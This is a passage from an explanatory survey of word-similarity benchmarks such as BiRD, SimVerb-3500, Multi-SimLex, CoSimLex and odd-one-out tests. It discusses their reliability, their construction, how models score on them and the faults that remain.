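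The Spearman–Brown formula converts BiRD's correlation of 0.937 between halves into a reliability of about 0.97 for the full scores. The same formula gave about 0.95 for WordSim-353 and 0.99 for SimLex-999. BiRD used 57,482 responses, or about 17 per pair. With 17 ordinary ratings per pair, raters who agreed as closely as those of WordSim-353 would produce a reliability of 0.96. This comparison is rough because the lists contain different kinds of pairs, but it shows no clear advantage for best-worst scaling. Better evidence for best-worst scaling comes from a 2017 experiment in which Kiritchenko and Mohammad used both methods to measure how positive or negative terms are. Best-worst scaling produced the more reliable scores.

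Scores from best-worst scaling have no fixed meaning outside the list of pairs being rated. Raters must pick one "most" related and one "least" related pair from every set of four, so the average score is always about 0.5, even if all the pairs are closely related. The method also cannot correct a misunderstanding that all the raters share.

Unlike the classic lists, BiRD tests how well a method combines two word vectors into one for a phrase. Of the four methods that Asaadi and colleagues tried, addition worked best, with a Pearson's r of 0.601 for fastText vectors. But addition ignores word order, so it gives *traffic light* and *light traffic* identical vectors and a cosine of 1, even though raters considered the two phrases only weakly related.

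### More verbs

SimLex-999 has only 222 verb pairs, made from 170 verbs. VerbNet, a dictionary that groups English verbs by meaning and grammar, has 101 top-level classes, and SimLex-999 has no verbs from 39 of them. *SimVerb-3500* (Gerz, Vulić and colleagues, 2016) has 3,500 pairs made from 827 verbs, with at least three verbs from almost every class. Most of the pairs come from the Florida free-association norms, and 347 are random combinations of unassociated verbs.

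The instructions for SimVerb-3500 follow those of SimLex-999. *Reply–respond* scores 9.79, *walk–crawl* 2.32 and *stay–leave* 0.17. At least ten people rated each pair, and two raters' scores correlated at 0.84 on average, compared with 0.72 for the SimLex-999 verbs. That improvement may be partly an artefact of how Gerz and colleagues collected the ratings. They divided the list among 70 groups of raters, and people in different groups had only 20 hand-picked pairs in common.

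Models did much worse on the new list:

| Model | SimLex-999 verbs (ρ) | SimVerb-3500 (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Best model that also uses dictionaries or databases | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Best model that learns from text alone | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The list's length does not explain the drop, because random samples of 222 SimVerb-3500 pairs gave nearly the same average scores as the whole list. Gerz and colleagues think the wider range of verbs is responsible. They also argue that models had reached the limit on the SimLex-999 verbs, where the best score of 0.73 exceeds the agreement of 0.72 between two raters. But models can score higher than that agreement, so there was room for improvement on both lists.

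Text-only skip-gram vectors have improved little since then. The best that Xue and colleagues trained in 2026, with separate vectors for each part of speech, scored about 0.37. GPT-4's written ratings had already reached 0.81, so the list is not unusually hard for every kind of model.

SimVerb-3500 has enough pairs to detect small effects. Xue and colleagues trained vectors on text reduced to its verbs, then trained them again with the adverbs restored. The score rose from 0.289 to 0.327, while adding the same number of random words instead gave 0.288. A gain of 0.038 on 3,500 pairs is significant even if the two models' scores correlate at only 0.5, but the same gain on the 222 verb pairs in SimLex-999 could easily be chance.

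SimVerb-3500 also comes with a standard split into 500 pairs for tuning and 3,000 for testing, which addresses the complaint that researchers tune their models on the test data. It does much less to address word frequency. Of its 827 verbs, 677 are in the most frequent quarter of verbs in the British National Corpus, and only 43 pairs consist of two verbs from outside that quarter. When Gerz and colleagues grouped the pairs by frequency, all the models did worse on less common verbs, especially models that learn only from text, although human raters disagreed by about the same amount in every group.

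### More languages

*Multi-SimLex* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) extends SimLex-999 to 1,888 English pairs and translates them into 11 other languages, including Mandarin, Spanish, Welsh and Kiswahili. The additions include 244 pairs from SimVerb-3500, 67 from the rare-word list CARD-660 and the first adverbs in any similarity dataset. Native speakers rated the pairs separately in each language, because translation can change how similar two words are.

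At least ten people per language rated all 1,888 pairs from 0 to 6. They reconsidered any score that differed from the other raters' average by at least 1.5 points. Vulić and colleagues then dropped the raters who agreed least with the rest. Both steps raise the agreement figures. The table covers seven of the 12 languages. Its last two columns give Spearman's ρ for fastText vectors and for multilingual BERT, a single language model trained on 102 languages.

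| Language | Agreement between two raters (ρ) | Correlation with English ratings | fastText | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.698 | – | 0.528 | 0.138 |
| French | 0.697 | 0.820 | 0.578 | 0.115 |
| Mandarin | 0.680 | 0.778 | 0.534 | 0.408 |
| Finnish | 0.646 | 0.800 | 0.607 | 0.162 |
| Kiswahili | 0.623 | 0.663 | 0.439 | 0.125 |
| Welsh | 0.619 | 0.827 | 0.363 | 0.033 |
| Russian | 0.530 | 0.780 | 0.422 | 0.085 |

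Coverage and vector extraction still complicate these scores. FastText seems to do better in Finnish than in English, but Vulić and colleagues left out the words and phrases it lacks, which number 347 in Finnish and only 12 in English. Multilingual BERT received each word without context, which often produces poor vectors. Removing the average and the three strongest directions from its vectors raised its English score from 0.138 to 0.321. Its higher score in Mandarin may have to do with spelling, since it splits Chinese words into single characters and near-synonyms often share a character.

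Vulić and colleagues used English data to choose how many strong directions to remove, then applied the same setting to every language. Removing ten directions raised fastText's score in all 11 languages for which they had these vectors.

#### What translation does to the pairs

The translators could not use the same word for both halves of a pair, even if their language had only one natural word for the meaning. Estonian translates both *wood* and *timber* as *puit*, so the translator used a compound that literally means "wood material" for *timber*. *Large–big* scores 5.9 out of 6 in English but only 2.7 in Spanish, probably because the translator had to use a less exact word.

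Other scores change because a word has different senses. *Bank–seat* scores 0 in English and 5.1 in Spanish, where *banco* can also mean a bench. The Welsh raters all gave *promise–swear* a 0, perhaps because they did not know the chosen word for *swear*. A low correlation between two languages can therefore reflect real differences in meaning, the translator's choices or unfamiliar words. When a second translator translated 100 of the pairs in each language, an average of 84.8% of the words matched the first translator's.

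Vulić and colleagues also combined the translations into 66 datasets that pair a word from one language with a word from another. They kept only pairs whose scores in the two languages differed by no more than 1.2 points. Bilingual speakers' ratings of three samples correlated with the automatic scores at 0.90 or more. But the 1.2-point limit removes the words whose meanings differ most between languages, so a model's good score on these datasets shows little about how it handles those words.

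### Rating words in context

Word pairs shown without context cannot test whether a model recognises which sense of a word is meant. Stanford's Contextual Word Similarities, which Eric Huang and colleagues released in 2012, contains 2,003 pairs and shows each word in a Wikipedia passage. Raters judge the words as the passages use them. But most pairs appear with only one set of passages, so the ratings don't show how much the context changed people's judgements.

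CoSimLex measures that change by having people rate the same pair of words in two contexts, each containing both words. In one English example, *put* and *give* score 2.88 in a passage where somebody "put it" a certain way and somebody else might "give" orders, but 7.83 in a passage where one character gives support to Julie and another puts her support behind Sandy.

*CoSimLex* (2019) describes a two-page survey designed to make sure raters took in the whole passage. On the first page, people read the passage and wrote down two words it brought to mind, without knowing which pair they would have to rate. They rated the pair on the second page. The paper also describes a plan to filter out careless raters by their first-page answers, and it uses a significance test to check whether a pair's ratings differed between the two contexts.

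A static embedding gives the same cosine in both contexts, so it always predicts a change of zero. *CALE* (Liétard and Loiseau, 2025) uses CoSimLex to test language models that were trained further to recognise whether marked words in two English sentences express the same concept. Each sentence has one marked word. For example, *distinguish* in "distinguish the different note values" and *recognize* in "recognize forms and shapes" express the same concept, but *recognize* in the sense of acknowledging a state expresses a different one.

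The table shows how well three models predicted the change in similarity between the two contexts, measured by Pearson's r. XLM-R is a multilingual language model, and XL-LEXEME is a version of it trained to distinguish the senses of a single word. The version of CALE tested here is also built on XLM-R.

| Model | English (340 pairs) | Croatian (112) | Slovene (111) | Finnish (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
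| XLM-R, middle layers | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| XL-LEXEME | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| CALE | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

CALE's scores also correlated more strongly with the ratings themselves than XL-LEXEME's did in all four languages (in English, for example, Spearman's ρ was 0.67 against 0.63). CALE's extra training used only English text, so some of what it learned evidently carries over to other languages.

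Most of CALE's leads over XL-LEXEME in predicting changes are too small to be reliable on lists this short. Using Steiger's test, Liétard and Loiseau found that the best model was significantly better than XL-LEXEME only in English. Even the gap of 0.16 in Finnish, with 24 pairs, could be chance. The best model in English, a CALE version built on XL-LEXEME, was significantly better than XL-LEXEME (0.70) but not XLM-R (0.69), presumably because its predictions are more like XL-LEXEME's than XLM-R's.

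Context also does not remove the problem of choosing a layer. XLM-R's first four layers scored 0.18 in English, compared with 0.69 for its middle layers.

### Finding the word that does not belong

Some researchers have given up numerical ratings of pairs. In the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Evaluating Vector-Space Representations for NLP*, José Camacho-Collados and Roberto Navigli propose a test based on a common vocabulary exercise. Given *apple*, *banana*, *lemon*, *book* and *orange*, the model must pick out *book*.

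The program removes each word in turn and calculates the average cosine among the remaining words. The model's answer is the word whose removal leaves the highest average, which is also the word with the lowest average cosine to the others.

Camacho-Collados and Navigli built a pilot dataset with eight topics, each with eight words that belong and eight that don't. For big cats, the outsiders range from *dog* and *mouse* through *savanna* to *car*. People found the outsider 98.4% of the time without help and every time when they could search the web. The best model, word2vec's CBOW, scored 73.4%, and GloVe between 40.6% and 56.3%, depending on its training text. The models had trouble with rare words such as *lynx*, with ambiguous names such as the car maker Smart, and with closely related outsiders such as *software* among technology companies.

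The two researchers contrast the near-perfect human result with the agreement of 0.61 on WordSim-353 and 0.67 on SimLex-999. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because a percentage of correct answers and a correlation between rankings are different quantities. Still, a question with one clear answer avoids arguments over whether a pair deserves a 6 or a 7. But with only 64 questions, the 95% interval around CBOW's score runs from about 62% to 83%, and it is probably wider because the questions within a topic share the same eight words.

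A larger version casts doubt on how clear the answers are. *Automated Generation of Multilingual Clusters for the Evaluation of Distributed Representations* describes WikiSem500, which has 13,314 questions in five languages. A program generated them from Wikidata, a database that records, for instance, that the Chicago Bulls are a basketball team. The outsider in each question may come from a neighbouring category, such as American football teams, or from a distant part of the database.

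On a sample of these questions, people got only 68.9% right, even though they could consult Wikipedia. Six people got 93% right on 15 hand-picked groups, and five of the six missed the same question. The dataset's creators therefore attribute the lower score to the wide range of topics. That is plausible, but the range also means that many questions test knowledge of companies, games and sports teams more than the meanings of ordinary words.

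The training text also affects the scores. GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia found the outsider in 50.0% of the questions, compared with 45.1% for vectors trained on news. The Wikipedia vectors have an advantage because the test is built from Wikidata, which covers the same subjects as Wikipedia. The test's scores correlated closely with performance in sentiment analysis, but so did those of WordSim-353.

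### Faults, remedies and remaining problems

| Fault | Remedy | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that mix similarity and relatedness | Re-rating WordSim-353 under a stated definition | Somebody has to choose the definition |
| Comparisons without a right answer, and no allowance for disagreement | Avraham and Goldberg's rankings and weights | Each relation needs its own dataset, and the existing ones are small |
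| Raters who use scales differently | Best-worst scaling, as in BiRD | Scores are relative to the list, and shared misunderstandings remain |
| Too few verbs | SimVerb-3500 | Most of its verbs are common |
| Too few rare words | CARD-660 | Many models lack vectors for its words |
| English only | Multi-SimLex | Translation changes some pairs, and coverage varies by language |
| One score for words with several senses | Ratings in context, as in CoSimLex | Few pairs outside English, and results depend on the layer |
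| Disputable numerical ratings | Finding the word that does not belong | Large versions test general knowledge and favour some training texts |
| Weak prediction of other tasks | Testing on the task itself | Slower, and the result may not apply to other tasks |
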